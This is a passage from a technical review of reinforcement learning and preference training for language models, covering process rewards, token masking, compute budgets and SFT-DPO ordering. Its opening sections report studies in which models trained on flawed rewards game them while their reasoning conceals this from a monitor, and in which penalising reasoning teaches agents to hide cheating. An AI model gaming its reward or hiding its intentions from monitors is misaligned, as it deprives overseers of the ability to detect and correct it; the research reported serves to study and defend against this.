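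Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when the reward on the answer is wrong. They trained three models on three tasks, each time with a correct reward for one version and a flawed reward for another. The flawed rewards favored answers that exceeded a stated word limit, ratings that preferred Gemini's responses to equally good ones by Claude, and programs that passed some tests but failed others. A monitor model then read the request and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing a different goal.

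The models trained on flawed rewards followed them in 87% of answers, compared with 5% for the control models, but the monitor caught only 18% of these cases. The researchers also scored the monitor by multiplying the share of the flawed-reward models' reasoning that it flagged by the share of the control models' reasoning that it correctly did not flag. The score averaged 0.17, while flipping a coin would score 0.25. A weaker monitor did slightly worse, and neither monitor could find information that was missing from the reasoning.

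Only some of the results show spillover. In the word-limit task, the reasoning mostly continued to discuss staying within the limit, while the answers ran to as much as three times the limit. The effect on unjudged text is clearer in the programming task, where the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". This can happen because the update covered every token, so the reasoning received the same advantage as the answer.

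As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt tell the model what the reward seems to favor. A language model compares high- and low-scoring answers from a first training run and writes candidate descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the one that most improves an untrained model's score. In a second run, they include this description in the prompt for half of the attempts but remove it for the update, so the model learns to state the goal without being told. The monitor flagged 85% of flawed-reward reasoning, up from 18%, and the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The models still followed the flawed reward in 79% of answers, so the method mainly exposes the behavior. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the rating task.

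An accurate reward can have the opposite effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) trained two small models, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. They planted hints in test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when a hint had influenced the answer. On the same kind of score, monitorability rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the data. After that, the changes ranged from a drop of 0.04 to a rise of 0.09. Training on instruction-following data helped most, while training one model on science questions made its reasoning less monitorable on code.

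These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the early figure is the best result from the first 300 steps. Yan and Hewitt also note that a monitor can do well on such tests just by detecting a mention of the hint. In their own experiments, the flawed goal came from training and did not appear in the prompt, which makes the test harder and closer to the failures that developers most want to catch.

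### Whether to leave reasoning unjudged on purpose

The main argument against judging reasoning is that a model can learn to satisfy the judge without behaving better. In OpenAI's March 2025 research, *CoT Monitoring*, penalizing reasoning that revealed cheating produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimization was light. With too much optimization, the agents still cheated often but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly in reinforcement learning.

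The policy is hard to follow in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, largely agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and noted that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for several models. Redwood also suggested that spillover from rewards on outputs could well matter more than these accidents.

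There is a good case for judging reasoning too. Uesato and colleagues found far fewer faulty steps behind correct answers when they trained against a process reward model. Yan and Hewitt's results also show that unjudged reasoning is not automatically informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore rewards openness. One call to a judge model checks the answer without seeing the reasoning, and another checks whether the reasoning openly names what influenced the decision. The model gets the highest reward only if it passes both checks. This gives it a reason to disclose influences that the trainer planted and therefore knows about. It is less clear whether the model would also disclose influences nobody planted.

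Whether a model gains by hiding its reasoning depends largely on what the judge rewards. It gains nothing by hiding its algebra from a judge that checks whether 3w + 3 = 18 follows from the line above, but it gains by hiding a plan to cheat if the judge penalizes the plan while cheating still raises the outcome reward. Earlier work that Yan and Hewitt cite found that reasoning can become obfuscated when its reward conflicts with the reward on the output.

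Judging only a few steps does not remove this danger. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which a model mentions harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so this would be about 15 attempts in a million. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goals, and general monitorability scores might not change. The review gives this outcome a probability of perhaps 3%, but nobody has established how much pressure is safe. A selection rule that sends suspicious passages to a judge would concentrate the pressure on the text that overseers most need to see. Step-level feedback is safer when it is limited to work that a judge can check, such as calculations and tool calls, and excludes passages where a model discusses what it is trying to do.

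## What selected feedback costs compared with feedback everywhere

The saving from training on a few steps instead of all of them depends on which part of the work a method leaves out. The table separates four kinds of work and shows how training only on step three of the rectangle solution affects each.

| Cost | What it covers | Effect of selecting step three |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | A person or model scores steps | The judge still reads steps one and two to find the error |
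| Rollouts | The model generates attempts and continuations | Testing a correction takes at least one new ending |
| Training pass | The software computes token probabilities and the change to each parameter | The pass leaves out steps four to six |
| Memory | The GPU stores intermediate results during the pass | A shorter text needs less |

Sparse training data automatically reduce only memory use and the computation in the training pass. Judging and rollouts can take more computation, because finding the right step may take more work than training on it.

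Generating rollouts often takes more time than any other part of reinforcement learning. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, cite measurements in which it took about 70% of GRPO's training time. In their own runs with Qwen3-8B, it took about half. A method that shortens only the training pass does not reduce the time spent generating rollouts.

### Why masking a token saves so little

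Masking a token means leaving its loss out of the update. Masking alone saves almost none of the compute in a training pass, even when 80% of the tokens are masked.

A language model computes the probability of "18" in "3w + 3 = 18" from all the text before it, so it has to process the problem and the first two steps through every layer, even if the trainer has masked those tokens. The same parameters also produced the model's internal representation of the earlier text, so calculating how to change them means working back through that text.

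The trainer can drop only the tokens after the last selected one. If 200 selected tokens are scattered at random through a 1,000-token answer, the last of them is on average the 996th, which leaves about four tokens to drop. High-entropy training, which trains on only a fifth of the tokens, therefore takes about as much compute per answer as ordinary training.

Pairs built at a single step leave out the rest of the solution, but training on a late step can still take a lot of compute. Suppose an agent makes a 50-token choice after 10,000 tokens of web pages and earlier actions. The training pass must process 10,050 tokens to learn from 50, and ordinary DPO code does this separately for the preferred and rejected versions.

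### Random subsets that keep the average update

Sang and colleagues shorten the text itself by cutting each answer at a random point and training only on what comes before the cut. The reward still depends on the whole answer. To compensate for the missing text, they use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a method from survey statistics:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{p_t}\,L_t$$

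$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L_t$ is the GRPO loss for token $t$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the trainer keeps the token and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability of keeping it. On average $m_t$ equals $p_t$, so each term averages $L_t$. The gradient is therefore also right on average, or unbiased, as long as every token has some chance of being kept.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, which contribute 2, 4 and 3 to the update, for a total of 9. The trainer cuts the answer after the first, second or third token with equal probability. It therefore always keeps the first token, keeps the second two times in three, and keeps the third one time in three. Each token's weight is the inverse of its probability of being kept, so the weights are 1, 1.5 and 3.

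| Cut after | Weighted contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 2 |
| Second token | 2 + 6 | 8 |
| Third token | 2 + 6 + 9 | 17 |

The three weighted totals average 9, which matches the full total for all three tokens. Without the weights they would be 2, 6 and 9, which average 5.7, because the later tokens would count too little. A trainer who always cut after the second token would get 6 every time and never learn from the third.

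The disadvantage is noise, since a single cut can give anything from 2 to 17. Sang and colleagues always keep at least the first 100 tokens, so the last token of a 1,000-token answer is kept in one cut out of 901 and is then given a weight of 901. Training software usually clips very large updates, and the exact guarantee no longer holds after clipping.

The experiment compared random cuts with two other ways of using about half the tokens. One kept each token with probability one half, and the other always kept the first half of the answer and applied no weights. The next table shows averages over five runs with Qwen3-8B.

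| Tokens used | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Peak memory | Training pass, per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% | 47.7 GB | 312 s |
| Random half | 76.8% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 47.8 GB | 312 s |
| Up to a random cut | 76.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 39.2 GB | 220 s |
| First half only | 63.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 33.8 GB | 183 s |

Masking a random half of each answer saved neither time nor memory. Cutting answers at random points reduced peak memory by 18% and the time for the training pass by 29%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Always keeping only the first half saved even more but clearly hurt accuracy, presumably because the model never learned from the ends of its answers.

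The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are less reassuring. With random cuts, the model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 67.0% on MATH but fell from 25.9% to 17.0% on AIME 2024. Sang and colleagues treat both results as equal to GRPO's because the confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals are wide, so a real loss on AIME is quite possible.

The total time per update for Qwen3-8B fell by 36%, from 628 to 401 seconds, but only 91 of the 227 seconds saved came from the shorter training pass. The rest came from other parts of the update, mainly generation, which the method is supposed to leave unchanged. If those parts had taken as long as before, the total would have fallen by about 15%.

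Random cuts select tokens without regard to whether they are decision points. The same formula would let a trainer keep important tokens more often, as long as the others kept some chance of selection. Sang and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget and ignoring correlations between tokens, noise is lowest when each token's selection probability is proportional to the size of its contribution. High-entropy training gives most tokens a probability of zero, so no weighting can recover their contributions.

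### Rewarding every segment on an equal budget

Feedback everywhere can also use far more resources than it appears to. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared process rewards with ordinary GRPO on equal budgets, using 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study.

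To compute their process reward, they cut each solution into six segments at five fixed positions and estimate the value at each cut by having the model write four continuations from it. They then add the change in estimated value across each segment to the usual GRPO advantage of its tokens. For example, if the value falls from 0.62 to 0.10 across the segment with the bad division, they add −0.52 to the advantage of each token in that segment.

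The software scores the continuations and then discards them. If the five cuts are evenly spaced, one continuation from each cut would add up to about two and a half full solutions of text, and four from each would add up to ten. Counting the original solution, continuations would make up ten-elevenths, or 91%, of the generated text, which is the share Singh and colleagues measured.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens. GRPO made 584 updates within that budget, and the process reward allowed only 50. The result depended on what the researchers held equal:

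- After the same number of updates, the process reward was ahead by 1.5 percentage points.
- After the same number of generated tokens, it was behind by 14.3 points.
- After the same amount of GPU time, it was behind by 7.8 points.

The gap in GPU time is smaller because generating text in large batches is relatively fast and the model never trains on the continuations. A full run took 0.14 hours with the process reward and 0.43 hours with GRPO. When the researchers stopped GRPO at 0.14 hours, GRPO was still ahead in all twelve pairs of runs.

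The lead at equal updates is also fragile. In a separate experiment with a learning rate ten times as high, any change in accuracy from a small weight on the process reward was within the study's three-point margin. A large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

### Cheaper versions

Singh and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the computation required, including writing fewer continuations from each cut, which added little noise to the update. They also tried replacing the continuations with a critic, a simple model that predicts the value from the language model's internal activations. They either used changes in the critic's predicted value as rewards or subtracted its prediction from the final reward as a baseline. The table gives the difference from GRPO in percentage points, on new runs.

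| Process reward | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The critic needs no extra generated text, so it does well when methods are compared at equal token counts. But fitting it lengthens training by nearly a quarter, and its small gain disappears when the comparison includes that time.

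A further study raised the length limit from 380 to 768 tokens and gave every method as much GPU time as GRPO took to use its token budget. The version with four continuations finished 3.3 points behind GRPO. A version that trained on the continuations instead of discarding them finished 5.2 points behind, because each round of training took 45 seconds, versus 6 for GRPO. The two best versions finished 1.1 points behind. One used a single continuation per cut, and the confidence interval for its deficit included zero. The other adapted VinePPO, an earlier method that estimates values with rollouts, and made four updates from each batch.

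The experiments used small models on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the short length limit affected the results. At 380 tokens, 73% of the model's initial solutions were cut off, so it partly learned to be brief. With the higher limit, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of about 14. Singh and colleagues also adapted earlier methods without reproducing them in full. They note that the original VinePPO, which used nine rollouts at every reasoning step, beat GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

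The main limitation for sparse feedback is that the cuts came at fixed positions, rather than at positions selected because the model had an important decision to make there. Some may have fallen in the middle of a calculation.

### An estimate for a single cut

Singh and colleagues did not test fewer than five cuts, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many tokens fewer cuts would use. With the process reward, each update used about 22,000 tokens for the original attempts. Generating one continuation from each of the five cuts added about 55,000 tokens, or 11,000 per cut. In the table below, the single-cut rows are estimates, and the others come from the researchers' repeat runs.

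| Cuts valued | Continuations per cut | Tokens per update | Updates on the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0 | 20,000 | 599 |
| One (estimate) | 1 | 33,000 | about 370 |
| One (estimate) | 4 | 66,000 | about 180 |
| Five | 1 | 75,000 | 163 |
| Five | 4 | 245,000 | 50 |

Valuing one cut with four continuations would take about a quarter of the tokens that five cuts would. GRPO would still make more than three times as many updates with the same number of tokens, so each single-cut update would have to be more than three times as useful as a GRPO update. With one continuation instead of four, it would have to be about 1.6 times as useful.

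That last figure is close to the efficiency gain Singh and colleagues measured for five cuts. They compared the updates with a separate estimate of the direction that improves accuracy, and found the process reward about 1.6 times as efficient per update as GRPO at the start of training. A single well-chosen cut might therefore roughly break even if it kept the whole benefit of five. However, for every reward they checked, the same test predicted higher accuracy than training reached.

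The estimate also assumes that the trainer already knows where to cut. Testing many cuts to find the right place would cancel the saving. Isolating the effect of a step in the middle of a solution requires two values, one before the step and one after it, which would nearly double the compute needed for the continuations.

### Choosing problems instead of steps

Singh and colleagues had more success selecting which problems to train on. Before each update, they drew 24 problems and used a simple critic to predict how often the model would solve each one. They trained on the six with predictions nearest 50% and two others chosen at random. The predictions take one pass over the problems and require no generated text. Problems near 50% are useful because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Questions for pivotal token search are chosen for a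 similar reason.

At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal GPU time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains persisted in new runs and on 1,543 previously unused test problems, and choosing eight of the 24 problems at random did not reproduce them. DAPO, which generates answers first and then discards uniform groups, lost 1.8 points on two Qwen3 models because the discarded answers still counted toward the budget.

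The gains are modest, and the other four models showed no clear improvement on the same pool of problems. Selection helped mainly when the model was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, so choosing those it had about a 50% chance of solving meant choosing easier ones. Selection also mostly made the model improve sooner. When the researchers doubled the budget for Qwen3-0.6B, the lead shrank from 1.9 to 0.5 points. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the runs that used selection, without extra computation.

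### The token bill for Critical Step Optimization

Reinforcement learning computes step values again at every update, while a preference dataset needs them only once per round, after which the trainer can reuse the pairs as often as needed. Li and colleagues counted the tokens needed to build one round of data each for CSO, ETO, and the version of Step-DPO that trains on every step.

All three methods begin with the agent attempting 123,000 tasks at an average of 1,381 tokens each, or about 170 million tokens in total. The researchers leave this total out of their comparison because it is the same for every method. The last column adds it back.

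| Method | Extra tokens | What they pay for | Total with the agent's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 141 million | Scoring every step | about 311 million |
| CSO | 168 million | Scoring, then rollouts from chosen steps | about 338 million |
| ETO | 212 million | Complete trajectories from Claude | about 382 million |

CSO uses 19% more extra tokens than Step-DPO, which makes its total about 9% higher. If scoring uses the same number of tokens in both, the rollouts take only 27 million tokens, and the judge accounts for most of CSO's extra tokens. With the process reward in GRPO, continuations account for most of the extra tokens instead.

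The cost estimate is incomplete in ways that probably favor CSO. It omits the tokens Claude uses to propose five alternatives at every step of a failed trajectory, and the time an agent spends waiting for web pages. It also counts Claude's tokens the same as those from the agent's own eight-billion-parameter model, although Claude's are likely to cost much more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that running trajectories to the end can be slow on complex tasks, and that this would be an obstacle to using the method in online reinforcement learning.

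CSO also uses many extra tokens per training example, about 250,000 if the 671 pairs in its final dataset came from one such round. Step-DPO and CSO differ much more in how many examples they produce than in the total resources needed to prepare them, so the argument for CSO depends on its pairs being better.

### Process rewards as a guide to exploration

All the comparisons with GRPO so far use process rewards to divide credit within attempts the model has already made. Process rewards may be more useful for finding successful attempts that the model would otherwise miss. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use them only for this purpose. Their method, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, repeats a cycle:

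1. Copy the current agent and train the copy for three updates with a process reward for every step.
2. Let the copy attempt new tasks, then replace its process rewards with the final outcomes.
3. Train the original agent for three updates with outcome rewards. Seven-eighths of the data come from its own attempts, and one-eighth from the copy's most successful ones.

The copy can therefore learn bad behavior from the process reward without passing on that reward's mistakes directly. When the researchers trained an agent on the process reward alone, its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its process reward kept rising.

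They tested the method with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also estimates advantages for individual turns. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Each cell gives the success rate without and then with the method, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
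| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GiGPO | 88.8% → 90.4% | 67.4% → 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 78.4% → 80.2% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 92.4% → 95.3% | 75.3% → 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 80.7% → 83.1% | 70.6% → 74.0% |

Many of the differences are within the variation between runs, but all twelve favor the method. The agent also seems to have explored more with the method, since late in training the researchers counted 623 repeated states, compared with 1,167 for GRPO. The gains were generally smaller for the larger model, which Liu and colleagues say is because it already tried a wider variety of approaches.

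The process reward has to be reasonably good, and the copy must train on it for only a few updates per cycle. With five or ten updates instead of three, the WebShop success rate fell back to GRPO's level. Adding a lot of noise to the process reward had about the same effect.

In the comparison with GRPO, however, Liu and colleagues' method uses about 2.3 times as many attempts and twice as many updates, and it also has to train the process reward model. They count 150 updates for both methods but leave out the updates to the copy. By their settings, each cycle of their method generates 896 attempts, while GRPO generates 384 for the same three counted updates.

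One of their controls separates the process reward from the extra work. When they trained the copy with outcome rewards and kept the rest of the cycle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 64.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 70.6% with process rewards and 65.1% with plain GRPO. The extra attempts alone were evidently not enough to produce the gain. But the researchers never gave plain GRPO 2.3 times as many attempts, so training it for longer might have worked as well.

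## Separating supervised training from preference training

Methods for training on selected steps usually start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li and colleagues looked for critical steps in a fine-tuned agent's failures, and Xiong, Payani and Fekri also ran SFT before collecting step-level pairs. Separating the two stages makes preference training smaller and easier to organize, but each stage can reverse some of what the model learned in the other.

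### Why SFT comes first

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and Wang and colleagues describe SFT as the stage that teaches it to follow instructions. SFT also helps sparse feedback by removing mistakes at routine steps, so that the remaining failures come from fewer places.

Suppose a pretrained model gets the halving step of the rectangle problem right 61% of the time and each of the other five steps right 80% of the time. It solves the problem 20% of the time, and only 31% of its failures first go wrong at the halving step. If SFT then raises the other five steps to 99% without improving the halving step, the model succeeds 58% of the time, and 91% of its failures begin at the halving step. Preference pairs for that one step can then address nearly all the remaining errors. The pairs are also easier to verify, because a solution with the halving step corrected goes on to succeed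 97% of the time, up from 51% before SFT.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found that training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 preference pairs for grade-school mathematics, without SFT first, did little to improve its accuracy. Replacing 1,000 of the pairs with SFT examples improved accuracy much more. The researchers reported a benefit of 15% to 20% from such a small share of SFT on tests like GSM8K.

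They then read 50 answers from each model. The pretrained model often gave an answer with no working, even when the prompt asked for numbered steps. Preference training alone produced longer text but not the requested format, and the answers tended to ramble. They attribute this to DPO keeping the model close to a reference model that doesn't reason in steps. Lowering β, which loosens this constraint, improved the mathematics scores slightly.

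One test problem separates the contributions of the two stages unusually well. Two pairs of heels, one at $33 and one at twice that, together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. The pretrained model priced the boots at $200. After training on 1,000 SFT examples, it wrote orderly steps and correctly totaled the heels at $99, but then subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model that also trained on 9,000 preference pairs correctly answered $104. A single problem proves little, and these pairs compared whole answers rather than single steps, but the error that remained after SFT was one wrong choice in an otherwise sound solution.

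SFT matters less when there are no routine steps to learn. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy, almost the same as the 89.87% from SFT alone. Their DPO loss has no reference model, and each question pair has one right label and one wrong one. With β = 1, the loss is

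$$-\log\sigma\big(\log p_w - \log p_l\big) = -\log\frac{p_w}{p_w+p_l} = -\log p_w$$

because the probabilities of the two labels, $p_w$ and $p_l$, add up to one. That is exactly the SFT loss. The researchers used β = 0.2, which changes the size of the updates but not which label they favor. A written solution has far more than two possibilities at each step, so lowering the probability of one wrong answer doesn't teach the model how to write a right one.

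### Computation per example

We can compare the compute each stage uses by taking one forward pass as the unit. In a forward pass, the model processes one answer and computes its probabilities. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about two units because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other calculates the change to the weights.

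| Training example | Forward passes | Backward passes | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one answer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| DPO on one pair | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| DPO on one pair, reference scores stored | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The reference model doesn't change during a round of training, so a trainer can compute its scores for a fixed set of pairs once and store two numbers per pair. The first pass over the data still takes eight units per pair, but each later pass takes six, so three passes take 20 units per pair instead of 24. Storing the scores also frees the memory that the reference model would occupy. If a new round brings new pairs and a new reference model, the trainer has to compute the scores again.

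The table assumes answers of equal length, but a pair at one step is shorter. Suppose the rectangle problem and each of its six steps are the same length. SFT on the complete solution then processes seven blocks at three units each, or 21 units, and whole-answer DPO takes 56. A pair at step three contains the problem and three steps in each version, so DPO on it takes 32 units, about one and a half times as much computation as one pass of SFT on the complete solution.

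Many experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The backward pass can then skip computing most of the weight gradients, so it takes closer to one unit than two. This saving may not appear in practice, as Feng and Yang saw no noticeable reduction in training time with LoRA.

These differences rarely determine a project's cost, because annotation usually costs more than training. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about $0.0002 per example. They paid $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write a solution and $0.0011 for it to judge a preference. For human annotators, they cite prices of $0.50 to $1 for a written answer and $0.67 for a preference.

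### Collecting data and training on different machines

Separate stages can run at different times and on different hardware. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ten kinds of text-based task, including twenty questions, Wordle and customer service. The agent attempted each task many times, and the researchers paired its best attempt with a randomly chosen worse one. They used a form of DPO because it let them collect attempts on some machines and train on others, and because it needs less computation than online reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts took the most computation. They expect that online reinforcement learning would have given stronger results.

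Separating the two stages also lets a developer try several preference datasets, each starting from the same SFT model, without repeating SFT if one attempt fails.

Preference data collected at selected steps depends more on the supervised stage than ordinary preference data does. The pairs in CSO came from one agent's mistakes. If the developer retrains that agent on better examples, it will make different mistakes, and some of the old pairs will correct errors it no longer makes. General preferences between chat answers go out of date more slowly.

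### Dividing a budget between the stages

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of examples has to decide how many should be demonstrations for SFT and how many should be preference pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this question in more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments covering summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Each experiment used up to 20,000 examples, with all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of them going to SFT.

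With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using all of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. As the total increased, the best share for preference data grew, often to three-quarters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT.

That comparison also shows why the compute per update is a poor guide to the total compute and annotation cost of reaching a given score. By the count of passes above, the smaller dataset needs an average of 6.75 units per example and the larger one 4.25, because the smaller one consists mostly of pairs. But going through the smaller dataset once takes 33,750 units, while the larger one takes 85,000. At the GPT-4o prices, annotation would cost about $7 for the smaller dataset and $40 for the larger one.

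The best way to split a budget between SFT and preference training depends on the relative prices of demonstrations and preferences. In simulations where a demonstration cost between one-fifth and ten times as much as a preference, spending a large share on SFT was best only when the total budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

Verified pairs at critical steps may fall well outside this range. CSO used roughly 250,000 extra tokens per pair, which would cost about 63 cents at the $2.50 per million tokens that Raghavendra and colleagues paid. That is more than 500 times the price of one of their preferences. The comparison is crude, because a small model generated many of CSO's tokens and because demonstrations of web research also cost far more than solutions to school problems. Still, the advice to spend most of the budget on preference data depends on preferences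 being inexpensive, and these pairs are expensive because each needs several proposals, a judge and a rollout. The developer of such an agent should probably continue with SFT until it stops helping before paying for critical steps.

Even inexpensive preference pairs don't always add much. On mathematics, the best mixture in these experiments was only modestly better than SFT alone. In Feng and Yang's experiments, SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05% accuracy, less than 0.2 points above SFT alone, with one run of each. Increasing the training data from 28,300 to 283,000 examples had raised accuracy by almost five points. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA also had a larger effect than adding DPO. On a second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, DPO's gains were no larger than the variation between random seeds.

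### Which model should learn from the labeled problems

A developer with few checkable problems must also decide which model should train on them. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for training a larger teacher first and then passing what it learned to the model that users will run, instead of training that model on the problems directly. They call this moving from sparse to dense reward, where "sparse" means a late reward and "dense" means a signal from the teacher at every token.

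Their procedure has up to four stages:

1. The teacher trains with GRPO on the labeled problems.
2. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on solutions that the teacher wrote.
3. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities supply feedback on each token.
4. If any labeled problems remain unused, the student trains on them with GRPO.

The second stage resembles SFT, but the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities instead of a single correct token. The third stage corrects the student in situations caused by its own mistakes, since those situations may never appear in the teacher's solutions.

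The table gives the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters and, except in the first row, a teacher with 8 billion. None of these runs includes the optional fourth stage.

| How the student learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student directly | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| From a teacher without GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| From a GRPO-trained teacher, second stage only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
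| From a GRPO-trained teacher, third stage only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| From a GRPO-trained teacher, both stages | 79.3% | 25.2% |

Despite its size, an 8-billion-parameter teacher that hadn't trained on the problems produced a worse student than training the student directly. The ordering was the same with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, with a Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and in programming, where the trained teacher raised the HumanEval score from 87.9% to 91.2%.

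Another experiment tested running the stages in sequence. The researchers used half of the labeled problems for the teacher and the transfer, which brought the student to 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half then raised it to 78.5%. Continuing with GRPO on the first half gave only 75.7%, so the gain came from new problems rather than more updates. Direct GRPO on all the problems had reached 75.9%. Reward-based training evidently worked better on a student that had first learned from good solutions.

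These comparisons hold the labeled data equal, but not the computation. Training an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO takes far more compute than training the student, so a developer with plenty of labeled problems and few GPUs might reasonably choose differently. CSO similarly relies on a stronger model.

### Forgetting between the stages

Nothing in the second stage's loss rewards the model for remembering the first stage. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that this can leave a permanent gap. They combine the two losses as

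$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the importance of preference training. The theorem concerns DPO followed by SFT, which happens when a developer fine-tunes an already aligned model on new material. It states that for some datasets, whatever the value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $f_\lambda$ stays above its minimum by at least a constant amount however long both stages run.

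A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows the reason. Let the DPO loss be $(\theta-1)^2$ and the SFT loss $(\theta+1)^2$. DPO moves the parameter to 1, and SFT then moves it to −1, where the two losses average 2, compared with 1 at zero. Training for longer only brings the parameter closer to −1. The actual proof is harder because DPO and SFT losses aren't quadratic. It treats the model as a single trainable layer on top of fixed features.

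The theorem doesn't cover SFT followed by DPO, the usual order for sparse feedback, and it doesn't imply that every pair of datasets conflicts. In the one-parameter example, two losses with the same minimum would cause no forgetting.

Fernando and colleagues propose two joint methods. In ALRIGHT, each update uses a DPO batch with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT batch otherwise. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the combined loss, and they prove that the gap between that loss and its minimum shrinks toward zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is from the best value it can reach alone, weights the two distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and updates the model on the loss with the larger weighted distance. Checking both losses before every update is slow, so a practical version checks them only occasionally. When it checked every 1,000 updates, training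 swung between the two goals.

They compared these methods with sequential training and with "Mix", which computes both losses at every update. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first number in each cell is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The second is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset.

| Method | SFT to DPO, 3:1 | SFT to DPO, 2:2 | SFT to DPO, 1:3 |
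|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

The two proposed methods had win rates 20 to 31 percentage points higher than sequential training. Their MMLU scores were sometimes higher and sometimes slightly lower, so the paper's claim of a consistent advantage there is too strong. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little time. Much of this difference comes from the number of passes. With equal batches, a Mix update takes 3 + 8 = 11 units per example and pair, while an ALRIGHT update averages 5.5 when $\lambda$ is one-half. Mix also uses twice as much data per update, so part of its longer running time goes to additional training.

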